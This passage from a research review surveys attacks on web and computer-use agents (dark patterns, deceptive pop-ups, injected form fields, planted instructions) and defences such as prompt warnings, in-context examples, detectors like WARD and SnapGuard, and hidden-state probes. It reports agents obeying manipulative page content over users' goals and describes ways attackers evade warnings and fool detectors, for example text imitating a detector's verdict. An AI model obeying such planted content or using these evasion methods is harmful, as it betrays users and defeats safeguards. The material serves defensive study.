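Cuvin and colleagues argue that more capable models are more vulnerable to dark patterns. Dark patterns worked in 38.5% of attempts against the 3-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL and in 73.7% against the 72-billion-parameter version. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more raised the rate from 37.6% to 71.2%, though OpenAI's o3 showed no such trend.

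More reasoning can make an agent more susceptible to advertising. In one example, an urgent pop-up promoted one of several air fryers. When Gemini was allowed little reasoning, it dismissed the pop-up as marketing and later chose a different product. When it was allowed much more, it also closed the pop-up, but the message stayed in its history, and Gemini later recalled it as a possible sign of quality and bought the promoted air fryer.

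But part of the trend may again be "security by incompetence". With the smallest reasoning budget, Gemini reached the user's goal in 16.4% of attempts and fell for the dark pattern in 37.6%, so at least 46% of attempts ended in neither. With the largest budget, that minimum drops to about 2%.

Ersoy and colleagues measured these outcomes separately. They ran six agents, all using GPT-4o, on four purpose-built websites with one dark pattern at a time. The agents fell for the pattern 41% of the time on average, ranging from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern. In 66% of its runs, Agent-E neither finished the task nor fell for the pattern, compared with 12% for Skyvern.

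Task failure doesn't explain the whole difference. Among completed tasks, Skyvern fell for the dark pattern in about 72% and Agent-E in about 28%, though Agent-E may have completed mainly the tasks where the pattern was easy to avoid. Ersoy and colleagues suggest that Skyvern and the similar agent BrowserUse prioritize clearing whatever blocks the task, even by accepting it.

These results also count against the claim by Cuvin and colleagues that vulnerability depends mostly on the underlying model. Their standalone agents differed from the others in both model and software, so Cuvin and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the two. Ersoy and colleagues kept the model fixed and still found a sixfold difference in vulnerability.

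In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on 16 types of dark pattern and checked whether the agents' written reasoning mentioned the manipulation. It often didn't, and even agents that noticed it tended to put finishing the task ahead of avoiding it. Agents supervised by people avoided more dark patterns, but the supervisors' attention narrowed and some manipulative designs still worked.

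## Warnings and worked examples in the agent's prompt

The easiest way to defend an agent is to add text to its prompt, which, unlike LaSM, doesn't require access to the model's weights. The text can be a warning, such as an order to ignore pop-ups, or a few worked examples that show the agent checking a page for suspicious content before it acts. Yang and colleagues call the second method in-context defence. They tested both methods on pop-ups, EIA's injected HTML and distracting advertisements, and their March 2025 paper comes closest to testing one defence across several attack families.

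### Why a warning helps in one case and not in another

With GPT-4o as the agent's model, warnings cut the success rate of distracting advertisements by 40% to 63% and that of pop-ups by only 7.6%, but raised that of injected HTML by 4% to 23%. These are relative changes, and they are only roughly comparable because the three attacks ran on three different agents. The warnings may have differed too, since Yang and colleagues took them from earlier work on the three attacks and don't print the wording for each.

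Advertisements are probably the easiest case because the agent can tell that a coupon has nothing to do with the user's request and only needs a reminder of which goal comes first. Even so, the reminder's effect seems to depend on the model. In the original study of these advertisements, a prompt that gave priority to the user's goal reduced distraction by pop-up advertisements only from 54.3% to 51.0% for the 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B.

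A warning about pop-ups works only if the agent can recognise one. Zhang, Yu and Yang suspect that agents can't reliably tell pop-ups from other parts of the screen, and a transcript from Yang and colleagues fits this. Their agent was told in capital letters to ignore all pop-ups, but it clicked one anyway and explained that the pop-up was a legitimate link.

The table shows how often agents clicked the pop-up in the tests by Zhang, Yu and Yang, which used models from 2024.

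| Warning in the system prompt | Screenshot-only, OSWorld | Set-of-Mark, OSWorld | Set-of-Mark, VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Ignore pop-ups | 95.9% | 93.4% | 60.3% |
| Ignore pop-ups and instructions to click | 52.0% | 72.3% | 60.2% |

The second warning did better on OSWorld, perhaps because it names something the agent can read on the screen. It made almost no difference on VisualWebArena, and the paper doesn't explain why. Zhang, Yu and Yang acknowledge that it could also make an agent ignore useful instructions on legitimate pages.

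Repeating the warning at every step for the screenshot-only agent reduced the clicks further. The agent still clicked a pop-up at least once in 32% of tasks, and it completed only 8% of tasks, compared with 18% without pop-ups. Rewording the pop-up so that it no longer openly asked for a click raised the 32% to 44%. That small edit took no search or optimisation, so an attacker who guessed the warning's wording could undo part of its benefit with little effort.

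Injected HTML is harder to defend against because its label reads like ordinary guidance. The EIA paper had already reported that three warnings barely changed the attack's success rate on GPT-4V. Yang and colleagues found three increases, but all their rates for this attack correspond to whole numbers of steps out of 171, so the increases amount to only 3, 5 and 17 extra successful attacks. The first two could easily be chance.

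The increase of 17, which came from the mirrored field, is harder to dismiss. The number of correct steps fell from 79 to 66, so the warning seems to have turned some right answers into wrong ones. A warned agent may look for signs that a field is safe, and only the injected field has a reassuring label. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Warnings in later studies

Tests on newer models also provide little evidence that short, general warnings work. Cao and colleagues added a warning to the system prompts of four agents and ran them on VPI-Bench's five platforms. Attack success fell for some combinations of agent and platform and rose for others, and the warning had no significant overall effect.

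*WARD* (2026), which presents a detector, used a warning as a baseline on the same benchmark. Claude Sonnet 3.7, with access to the whole computer, still completed 33.0% of the attacks on average, compared with an average of 33.7% in Cao and colleagues' figures for the same agent without a warning. The attack success rate fell from 16.7% to 5.6% on the BBC pages but rose from 31.7% to 42.2% on Amazon. The two papers may have used slightly different set-ups, so these individual changes are less reliable than the general impression that the warning did very little. In *WARD*'s tests, a browser-use agent with a warning completed 75.0% of the attacks.

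In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested warnings from three earlier papers against ordinary-looking pop-ups, using the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. None of the warnings lowered the attack success rate, which rose from 92.0% to between 96.5% and 98.7% against a screenshot-only agent, and from 89.3% to between 89.4% and 93.7% against a browser-use agent.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, argues that the problem is architectural, because current models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text and a better system prompt doesn't change that. This explains well why warnings fail against planted instructions. It explains less about EIA, because most of EIA's labels contain no instruction that the agent could confuse with the user's.

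A warning can also direct the agent's attention to the wrong text. *SynChain* (2026) describes a "sandwich" defence, which puts one reminder before the user's request and another after it. The first tells the model to check the request for injected instructions. But in the attacks *SynChain* studies, the request is clean and the malicious text is in the agent's memory or skills (stored procedures that it loads when needed). The paper predicts that the reminders will help less against these attacks, because they may not be in view when the malicious text takes effect.

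### How in-context defence works

A language model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its input, without retraining. In-context defence uses such examples to teach the agent a routine for examining the page. Yang and colleagues build each example by pairing an input like those the agent normally receives with a model answer in the agent's usual format. The input includes a screenshot, a user's request, and whatever else the agent gets, such as numbered boxes or a list of HTML elements.

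In a malicious example, the page contains an attack. The answer starts with a risk analysis that lists the deceptive or distracting elements as things to ignore. It then gives a plan for the next action, if the agent normally writes one, and the action itself, which uses only the remaining elements. In a benign example, the page is ordinary, and the agent notes in its risk analysis that nothing is unusual before carrying on. The benign examples are meant to keep the agent from seeing threats where there are none.

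The program puts these examples into the conversation history, as if the agent had already handled those pages. When a new page arrives, the agent continues the pattern and writes a risk analysis first.

The order matters in principle because these models write from left to right. If $Q$ is the page and request, $H$ the examples, $r$ the risk analysis and $p$ the plan, the probability of a particular answer under the defence-first order is

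$$\Pr(r \mid Q, H) \cdot \Pr(p \mid r, Q, H)$$

so the plan can take the analysis into account. If the plan comes first, the agent chooses $p$ before any analysis exists, and it may then write an analysis that excuses the plan. In one failure, the agent planned to click a pop-up, noted in its analysis that the window was "atypical", and went ahead because clicking seemed to fit the task.

### What the examples achieved

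The table gives attack success rates for GPT-4o. For the third column, Yang and colleagues asked for a risk analysis but left out the malicious examples.

| Attack | No defence | Written warning | Risk analysis without malicious examples | In-context defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups | 58.3% | 53.8% | 55.3% | 5.1% |
| Injected form, message in its text | 41.5% | 43.3% | 48.5% | 11.7% |
| Injected form, message in an aria-label | 42.7% | 45.6% | 53.8% | 17.0% |
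| Mirrored field | 42.7% | 52.6% | 52.0% | 3.5% |
| Advertisements, three settings | 24.5%, 26.6%, 17.4% | 14.6%, 13.5%, 6.4% | 0% in all | 0% in all |

In-context defence reduced the attack success rate by 91.2% for pop-ups, by 60.1% to 91.8% for injected HTML and by 100% for advertisements. In the pop-up test, the reductions were 91.5% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 88.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two other models from 2024. Warnings reduced the success rate far less.

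The 5.1% for pop-ups is a rate per step. If the steps were independent, an agent that saw a pop-up at each of ten steps would have a 41% chance of clicking at least one.

The third column shows that the attack families need different defences. Asking for a risk analysis was enough to stop every advertisement, so the worked examples added nothing there. For injected HTML, the same request raised the attack's success rate by 17% to 26%. An agent that looks for risks without knowing what this attack looks like apparently does worse than one that doesn't look. Counting the tests of warnings, injected HTML succeeded more often in six tests where the prompt asked for general caution.

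The 5% reduction may understate how much a risk analysis alone helps against pop-ups. Yang and colleagues kept the three benign examples because the agent needed some examples to get its output format right. In each one, the risk analysis is that nothing is wrong, and the agent may have copied that conclusion along with the format.

On pages without an attack, the defence did little measurable harm. SeeAct's share of correct steps fell from 87.7% to 84.8%, a difference of five steps out of 171. The agent in the pop-up test completed 45.8% of its tasks with the defence and 40.3% without it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the examples also helped it plan, though the difference is only about four tasks out of 72. They did not run this test for advertisements because that dataset has no clean pages.

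Examples also make the first request to the model longer and more expensive, although a provider can store the repeated part for later requests. The agent sometimes departs from the required output format, which can make it fail at an ordinary task.

### The number and order of examples

One malicious example worked about as well as three. When the prompt also included three benign examples, pop-ups succeeded 2.2% of the time with one malicious example, 4.7% with two and 0.3% with three. Yang and colleagues attribute these differences to random variation, which seems right given that two examples did worse than one. So a developer could respond to a newly discovered attack by writing a single example.

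The same variation weakens the paper's conclusion about order. With the risk analysis first, the examples reduced the pop-ups' success rate, measured by clicks, by 99.5%, to 0.3%. With the plan first, they reduced it by 90.3%, to 5.7%. But the rate also varied between 0.3% and 4.7% when the number of examples changed, and it was 5.1% in the main test, which put the analysis first. The gap between the two orders is therefore only slightly larger than differences that the paper attributes to chance.

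Putting the analysis first is still sensible, since the argument about left-to-right writing is sound and the failed transcript illustrates it. However, the plan-first agent completed slightly more tasks (49.2% compared with 44.4%). Repeated runs of each version would show whether either difference is real.

### What the scores leave out

For injected HTML, Yang and colleagues counted a step as successful if the agent either filled in the real field or refused both fields. The defence raised the share of successful steps on pages with a mirrored field from 46.2% to 81.9%, but the paper doesn't separate the two outcomes. Refusing protects the user's details but leaves the form unfinished, and the site's owner can make that happen on every visit.

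Only five additional steps went wrong on clean pages, far fewer than if the agent had simply been refusing everything. It seems to have reacted to something on the altered pages, perhaps the unusual label or the two matching fields. That is a real ability, even if the score overstates how often the agent finished the user's task.

The perfect result on advertisements is weaker evidence, because every test screen contained a box the agent was supposed to reject. A program that closed every box would have got the same score. The agent also had no benign examples to discourage it from rejecting things. The search setting, which Yang and colleagues left out, would have been a better test with corrected labels.

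Task completion is also a poor measure of the pop-up defence, because pop-ups did not lower it. Without any defence, the agent completed 41.7% of its tasks with pop-ups present and 40.3% with none.

### Would examples of one attack protect against another?

There were nine malicious examples, three for each family, and each family's examples matched the attack in the test. Yang and colleagues call the nine a unified set but also describe separate examples for each agent, so it isn't clear whether any agent received all nine. Either way, every agent had already seen examples of the kind of attack it was tested on.

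One test did use less similar examples. The pop-ups in the examples looked different from those in the attacks and deceived the agent in a different way. The attack success rate fell by 89.0%, to 6.4%, compared with 0.3% for closely matched examples. So the agent hadn't merely memorised one design. But the examples and the attacks were all pop-ups, and an agent can learn to distrust windows that ask for a click without learning anything about form fields.

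No experiment in the paper gave an agent examples of pop-ups and then attacked it with injected HTML, or the reverse. The existing results suggest that examples of one attack would protect poorly against the other. A general request to look for risks failed against both, which implies that the agent needs to know what it is looking for. But a worked example shows how to reason about a page as well as what to distrust, and some of that reasoning might carry over to other attacks. A fair test would use one agent that can encounter all three attacks, leave out one family's examples at a time, and count refusals separately from completed steps.

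Later work on prompts hasn't filled this gap. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) presents defensive prompting as a response to both prompt injection and subtly altered inputs, and says these prompts need to keep up with new attack techniques. The need to keep up is well supported, but the survey overstates what defensive prompting can do about altered inputs, since the warnings that Wu and colleagues tried against altered images didn't help.

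Ding and colleagues come closest to a test on varied attacks. They added one instruction to the system prompt, telling the agent to identify and refuse harmful actions, but gave it no matching examples. They then tested the agent on 50 OS-Blind tasks with mixed hazards.

| Agent | Attack success without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 100% | 100% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 96% | 90% |
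| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 50% |

Ding and colleagues drew these tasks from the 89 on which Opus had failed in all three runs, so they were especially hard for Opus. Choosing tasks that way can make any second attempt look like an improvement. The effect is probably small here, because an attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three new runs, so Opus getting lucky in one or two of them wouldn't have changed the result. The drop to 50% is therefore good evidence that a strong model can apply a general instruction to specific dangers. Ding and colleagues report one rate for the whole mix of tasks, so we can't tell whether the instruction helped with pop-ups and phishing pages or mainly with tasks such as running a malicious script.

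Another result from the same study may partly explain why a general instruction misses some attacks. On the tasks without pop-ups, when the Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step. They rarely reconsidered after that, although many attacks appear only later. With in-context defence, the model analyses the risks again on every page, which should work better against those attacks than an instruction it seems to apply only once.

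The one later test of in-context defence covered only pop-up attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that four examples helped a screenshot-only agent, mainly against attacks that resembled those examples, but didn't help a browser-use agent.

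## Detectors that flag malicious text or screenshots

A detector inspects what the agent is about to read and raises an alarm if the content looks malicious. Because it is separate from the agent, developers can add one without changing the agent's prompt or model, and it only has to check the content, not complete the user's task as well. Developers decide what happens after an alarm. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) runs a detector alongside the agent and blocks the agent's next action when the detector raises an alarm. The user can then approve the action or let the task end.

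Two rates describe a detector's accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of malicious inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Both are needed to judge a detector, because one that flags every input catches every attack but also flags every harmless input.

### How detectors decide

The simplest detection method is to ask a capable model whether the input contains a malicious instruction. PromptArmor does this for text with GPT-4o, and a developer can do the same with a screenshot.

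Known-answer detection prompts a language model to repeat a random string and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't return the string, it has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. This tests whether the text can hijack a model, so it would miss a false form label, which contains no instruction, and a malicious instruction that the model ignored. DataSentinel builds on this check by training the detecting model in a simulated contest with an attacker that learns to evade it.

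Other detectors learn from labelled examples. An embedding classifier turns each text or image into a list of numbers, with similar content getting similar numbers, then fits a simple rule to separate the malicious lists from the harmless ones. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make it give the right label. Meta's PromptGuard, a small model with 86 million parameters, was trained this way.

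JailGuard looks for images altered by an attacker. It makes several slightly changed copies of an image, has a model describe each one, and flags the image if the descriptions differ too much. Small changes should disrupt the effect of a calculated perturbation, while the descriptions of an ordinary photograph should stay similar.

### Twelve detectors and six attacks

WAInjectBench (Liu et al., October 2025, revised 2026) tests ten individual detectors of these kinds and two ensembles, which raise an alarm if any member does. Besides the 991 malicious texts, the benchmark has 2,707 harmless texts, 2,022 malicious images and 948 harmless images. The text detectors receive one segment at a time, such as a comment or a form label. In the main test, none of the detectors had been trained on attacks on web agents.

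The best detector of each kind relied on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table shows the share of malicious inputs each one flagged.

| Attack | PromptArmor, reading text | GPT-4o, reading screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| VPI-Bench | 96% (web pages), 55% (emails and messages) | 94% |
| EIA, with an explicit instruction | 92% | 78% |
| EIA, without one | 0% | not applicable |
| WASP | 61% | 93% |
| Pop-ups | 1% | 75% |
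| VWA-Adv, caption with an explicit instruction | 40% | 0% for all VWA-Adv screenshots |
| VWA-Adv, caption without one | 0% | 0% for all VWA-Adv screenshots |
| WebInject | not applicable | 0% |

The two EIA rows are the clearest evidence that text detectors depend on explicit instructions. PromptArmor caught nearly all of the fake identity checks but none of the labels that merely indicate where to type an address. A detector that receives only the label, without the rest of the page, has no evidence that it is false.

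PromptArmor missed almost all of the pop-ups, even though they contain an explicit instruction. The same model, GPT-4o, caught three-quarters of them in screenshots. Liu and colleagues think that the headline about the user's request obscures the instruction in the text, and that the change to the page's layout makes the screenshot easier to judge. The 75% figure may somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy, because the harmless screenshots came from clean web pages with no harmless pop-ups added for comparison. GPT-4o might also have flagged a real cookie notice.

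None of the detectors could reliably distinguish screenshots with maliciously altered pixels from harmless ones. The ensemble of image detectors flagged 13% of the WebInject screenshots and 12% of the VWA-Adv ones, but it also flagged 17% of the harmless screenshots. JailGuard, the only detector designed to find images of this sort, flagged 5.4% of the WebInject screenshots and 5.0% of the harmless ones.

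Some detectors score each input and flag any that score above a threshold, so they might have failed only because of a badly chosen threshold. To check this, Liu and colleagues calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The four detectors they checked, including JailGuard and both embedding classifiers, had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.61, so no threshold would have made them useful.

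### Training on one attack and testing on another

The weak results might simply reflect a lack of relevant training, so Liu and colleagues trained the embedding classifiers on attacks against web agents. They trained each classifier on half of one attack's examples and half of the harmless examples, then tested it on the other half of every attack's examples and of the harmless ones.

After training on WASP, the text classifier caught 90% of the WASP texts it hadn't seen, compared with none before. It caught none of the other attacks and raised no false alarms, so it had learned to recognise WASP rather than to flag text more readily in general.

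Liu and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to differences in wording between the attacks. The size of the training set probably matters too. Half of the WASP texts is only 42 examples, against about 1,350 harmless ones. A classifier trained on that mix can do very well by learning the style of those 42 and labeling everything else harmless. The result shows that this kind of classifier doesn't transfer when it learns from so few examples, but it doesn't show that transfer is impossible.

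Some image classifiers did transfer to attacks they weren't trained on. One trained on EIA screenshots also caught many attacks from WASP and VPI-Bench, but it flagged about 11% of harmless screenshots. The classifier trained on VWA-Adv flagged 20% of them. Those trained on WASP, WebInject or VPI-Bench flagged 3% or fewer but did poorly on unfamiliar attacks. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from classifiers flagging more screenshots overall, whether harmful or not.

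### Small classifiers or hard attacks?

Two 2026 papers from overlapping teams, Chen et al. and *WARD*, help distinguish misses caused by weak classifiers from those caused by attacks that are hard to detect. Both papers tested large general-purpose models as detectors and trained small ones. Their detectors received the page's text, the screenshot and the user's request together. The table shows true positive rates on three attacks that also appear in WAInjectBench.

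| Detector | Tested by | Pop-ups | VPI-Bench | EIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chen and colleagues | 76% | 78% | 93% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no special training | Chen and colleagues | 23% | 42% | 45% |
| WebAgentGuard-8B, the same model after training | Chen and colleagues | 90% | 88% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | *WARD* | 99.6% | 85% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | *WARD* | 99.7% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen-3.5-0.8B, no special training | *WARD* | 74% | 68% | 79% |
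| WARD-0.8B, the same model after training | *WARD* | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without special training, larger models detect attacks better, but a small model can match a large one if it is trained on suitable examples. WebAgentGuard was trained on about 5,400 synthetic pages, nearly half of which contained an instruction at a random position. The instructions came from a general-purpose dataset and were unrelated to pop-ups or form fields. WebAgentGuard still caught most examples of all three attacks, so a detector can learn something the attacks share.

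The older detectors also did badly in these tests, but some of them had no access to the attack. In *WARD*'s version of the pop-up test, the pop-up was only in the screenshot, which text detectors don't read, so they had no way to tell attacked pages from harmless ones. PromptArmor flagged 88% of the attacked pages, and its precision implies that it flagged about 88% of the harmless ones as well.

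So weak classifiers and incomplete inputs explain much, but not all, of the failure on attacks that contain a readable instruction. PromptArmor uses a strong model, yet Liu and colleagues found that its true positive rate on WASP fell from 70% to 36% when they rewrote the texts by hand to remove the explicit instructions but keep the intent. They did not optimise the rewrites against the detector. (The 70% is higher than the 61% in their main results, and they don't explain the difference.)

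Chen and colleagues and *WARD* each report a single 100% rate for the whole EIA attack, while the benchmark results differ sharply between labels with and without an explicit instruction. Seeing the whole page might help a detector notice a false label, for example because the page already has another field for the same detail, but a single rate doesn't show how often this happened.

### False alarms on a whole page

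A false positive rate of 2.48% sounds low. That is how often the text ensemble flagged harmless comments and issues in WAInjectBench, but a forum page has many comments, and one alarm is enough to stop the agent. The harmless comments came from 120 pages with 806 segments, or about 6.7 per page. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one on a page is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0248)^{6.717} \approx 0.155$$

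or about 15.5%, as Liu and colleagues calculate. An agent that reads ten such pages would have about an 81% chance of at least one false alarm. The true figure would be lower if alarms cluster on a few unusual pages, but it would still be far above 2.48%.

Attacks are also much rarer on the web than in a benchmark. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 forum pages contain a planted comment like those in WASP. The ensemble would catch about six of them and stop the agent on about 1,550 harmless pages. PromptArmor alone would catch the same six, since the other four detectors in the ensemble caught no attacks on WASP that it missed. Its false positive rate is 0.25% per comment, or about 1.7% per page, which would produce roughly 170 false alarms. A user who had to approve each one would probably stop reading the warnings.

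A detector that examines a whole page at once makes one decision per page instead of one per segment, but its false alarms still add up over the steps of a task. *WARD* measured this on ordinary WebArena tasks, using a GPT-4o agent that took about 9.5 steps per task. WebAgentGuard-8B raised false alarms on 13.1% of steps. If these were independent, about 74% of tasks would have at least one. Measured task performance fell by only 7.9%, perhaps because the alarms clustered and because the agent would have failed many of the interrupted tasks anyway. Chen and colleagues had reported only a slight loss in performance for the same detector on two WebArena sites, and found that letting the user confirm a flagged page once recovered part of that loss.

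### SnapGuard

SnapGuard, which Du and colleagues designed for screenshot-only agents, combines a measurement of the image with a search for suspicious words. It uses no large model, so it avoids the delay of running GPT-4o on every screenshot, and it uses no examples of attacks.

The measurement concerns how much the fine detail varies across the screenshot. At each pixel, SnapGuard calculates how sharply the brightness changes, written $\nabla x$, and then takes the variance of those values over the whole image:

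$$\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla x\|^2\right] - \left(\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla x\|\right]\right)^2$$

An ordinary web page mixes sharp text, photographs and blank space, so its variance is high. Du and colleagues argue that malicious content tends to make the image smoother and more uniform. They set the threshold at 4,450 so that at most 5% of harmless images fall below it. Two harmless examples in the paper scored about 17,000, and two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672.

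To check the text, SnapGuard runs text recognition twice, once on the original screenshot and once on a copy with the nearly white areas inverted, which brings out pale text on a white background. It then uses a set of rules to search for phrases that invite a click, ask for credentials, offer a link or try to override the user's request.

Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on the WAInjectBench images. The table compares SnapGuard with their own run of GPT-4o, so the GPT-4o figures differ slightly from those above.

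| Images flagged | SnapGuard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless single images | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless screenshots | 14% | 0% |
| EIA | 80% | 80% |
| Pop-ups | 70% | 84% |
| WASP | 71% | 92% |
| VPI-Bench, browser and whole computer | 82%, 81% | 89%, 93% |
| WebInject | 53% | 0% |
| VWA-Adv, altered photograph alone | 75% | 4% |
| VWA-Adv, screenshot of the whole page | 13% | 0% |

SnapGuard took 1.8 seconds per image, while GPT-4o took 14.5. On average, SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks and GPT-4o caught 55%, but SnapGuard's whole advantage came from attacks that alter pixels. GPT-4o did as well or better on every attack that a person could read. When the altered photograph was part of a page, as in the VWA-Adv screenshots, SnapGuard gave no useful warning because it flagged those screenshots about as often as harmless ones.

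The 53% on WebInject would be a real advance if it holds up. However, nearly all the attacked screenshots in the benchmark have numbered Set-of-Mark boxes, and the WebInject ones don't. Boxes add sharp edges, so a screenshot without them could have lower variance even if it hasn't been attacked. Half of the harmless screenshots also lack boxes, and a separate false positive rate for that half would help show whether the detector is responding to the attack or to the missing boxes.

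In the paper's main comparison, SnapGuard has an F1 score of 0.75 and GPT-4o has 0.71. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The test set has more than twice as many malicious images as harmless ones, so false alarms lower F1 less than they would in a balanced set. With 14% of harmless screenshots flagged, an agent that views ten unrelated harmless pages would have about a 78% chance of at least one false alarm.

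Comparisons between papers are also less reliable than the shared benchmark suggests. Liu and colleagues found that the image embedding classifier flagged fewer than 1% of harmless images, but a detector of the same name and design flagged 21% to 30% in tests by Du and colleagues. The two teams probably set the threshold differently.

The rules for suspicious phrases contributed most to SnapGuard's results. When Du and colleagues replaced them with the general-purpose model Llama 3 8B, SnapGuard caught only 37% of attacks, and false alarms doubled from 9% to 18%. It caught 49% without the variance check and 57% without the inverted view. It is a little surprising that a list of patterns outperformed a language model. Random noise hardly affected the results, but an attacker who knew the patterns could reword the text to avoid them, which would be a harder test.

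### WARD

*WARD*, by contrast, uses a very large training set, with 177,585 examples from 709 web addresses and 10 simulated platforms. A program adds attacks to real pages as pop-ups, banners, alerts, footers and similar elements. On the simulated platforms, the attacks appear as posts, emails, messages or product descriptions. The malicious text may be in the HTML, the screenshot or both.

About half of the examples are harmless, and many of those put an ordinary message in the same kind of banner, pop-up or post that the attacks use, so a detector can't do well by flagging every pop-up. The separate test set was built the same way with new sites. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 97% of its attacks but flagged about 17% of the harmless pages. WARD-0.8B caught 99.6% and flagged about 1%. On the WebArena tasks, it raised false alarms on 0.26% of steps, which would affect roughly one task in forty.

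The paper also reports results from training with part of the data left out, which is the closest these studies come to a fair test of transfer between attack families. The table shows true positive rates for the smaller and larger WARD models.

| Training data | Pop-ups | EIA | VPI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only posts, emails and other user content | 81%, 88% | 88%, 91% | 99%, 100% |
| Only overlays on real pages | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 76%, 80% |
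| Both | 99.7%, 99.96% | 100%, 100% | 99%, 100% |

A detector trained only on posts and messages still caught more than 80% of pop-ups, whereas the text classifier trained on WASP recognised nothing else. *WARD*'s attacks share the same goals in both halves of the data, such as leaking information or taking an unauthorised action, so the model could learn to recognise instructions aimed at an agent wherever they appear. But leaving out one half still lowered scores by 12 to 22 points on the attacks most like that half. Training on both halves covers pop-ups, forms, emails and posts, so WARD's perfect results on older benchmarks are stronger evidence that it works on new sites than that it works on new kinds of attack. Zhang and colleagues have since tested it on ordinary-looking pop-ups.

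A detector reads the attacker's content, so the attacker can try to mislead it too. Chen and colleagues added text that openly told the detector to report the page as harmless. Detection of VPI-Bench attacks rose to 100%, presumably because such an instruction is itself suspicious. *WARD* used less obvious text, which imitates the detector's output format and declares the page harmless. With this text in the HTML, WebAgentGuard-4B caught 47% of EIA attacks, down from 95%. WARD-0.8B's detection rate fell to 35% before it was trained on such attacks. After training on 21,000 further examples, half of them attacks of this kind, it again caught every attack, including those with imitations it hadn't seen.

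The last stage of training uses an adaptive attacker, a language model that writes an attack, learns whether the detector caught it and why, and tries again. The successful attacks become training data. With ten tries per case on new sites, this attacker beat the smaller WARD model in 28.8% of cases before the last stage and 5.6% afterwards. This test favours WARD because the same procedure and attacking model produced both the training and test attacks. A second test avoided this by using a different attacker and text-only tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. The attack succeeded in about 3% of cases against WARD and 92% against PromptArmor.

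On VPI-Bench, adding WARD cut the average rate of completed attacks from 34% and 77% to zero for the two tested agents. WARD finished its check before the agent chose its next action, so it added no delay. The paper acknowledges that WARD may not stop pixel attacks such as WebInject, which contain no readable message. It argues that these attacks require too much access to be practical, but MIRAGE and WebMirage succeeded against open models with control of a single image.

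### Reading the agent's internal state

A developer who has the agent's weights could use a probe instead of a separate detector. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes as it reads a page, before it writes anything. If the hidden states encode whether a page contains an attack, a probe might detect the attack before the agent acts, with almost no extra computation.

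In June 2026, Li and colleagues tested this idea on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 80 recorded tasks from Mind2Web. They placed an attack at one step of each task, either in a visible banner over the screenshot, in an entry in the accessibility tree, or in text returned by a tool. They trained a separate probe for each placement on 48 tasks and tested it on 20.

The banner probe had a near-perfect AUC of 0.998, compared with 0.705 for the accessibility-tree probe and 0.771 for the tool-text probe. But the clean pages had no banner, so the banner probe might have detected only that a banner was present. To test this, Li and colleagues put other banners in the same place, with the same font, size and colour, and ran the same probe on them.

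| Banner | AUC against clean pages | AUC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | not applicable |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe couldn't distinguish a malicious banner from gibberish. It mostly responded to a block of text on top of the page. It was somewhat better at distinguishing malicious banners from harmless instructions, so the meaning of the text may have had some influence, but that comparison used only five harmless instructions.

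The tests on page text had a different flaw, which is that adding an attack to the accessibility tree made the agent's input longer. A classifier that received only four numbers, including how much longer the input was than the clean version, reached a perfect AUC of 1.000. That difference was zero for every clean step and positive for every attacked one, so it was enough to separate them. A detector in real use would not have the clean version to compare with. When Li and colleagues compared malicious text with harmless text of roughly the same length, the probes usually gave the harmless text the higher score.

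They also trained a probe on both kinds of text attack and tested it on banners, where its AUC was 0.512, no better than guessing. This result can't rule out a single internal signal for malicious instructions wherever they appear, although the probe should have found some of that signal if the model had one. With 20 test tasks, the AUC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.40 to 0.62, and the probe may have learned length instead. The study also labeled only whether an attack was on the page and didn't measure whether it worked. A probe that predicted when the agent was about to obey an attack might behave differently.

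## Ordinary-looking pop-ups with a hidden destination

WARD caught every attack in VPI-Bench, but those attacks contain explicit instructions to the agent, such as to find a file and upload it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the same defences also catch pop-ups that look like routine notices, such as a request to sign in again. The harmful part is the button's destination, which appears only in the page's HTML. WARD-2B, the larger WARD model, stopped almost none of these pop-ups, even though they belong to the same attack family as the ones in VPI-Bench.

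### Ten sites, six pop-ups, three payloads

The benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, covers ten websites, including Amazon, Booking, BBC, Walmart, Airbnb and several sites for finding tutors or childcare. Each site has one harmless task, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television on Walmart or summarising the day's news on BBC. Each page is a screenshot of the real site with a pop-up drawn over it.

The six pop-ups are two human-verification checks, two sign-in prompts, one request to send notifications and one offer of a browser extension. Their wording is the same on every site and gives no hint of what the attacker wants.

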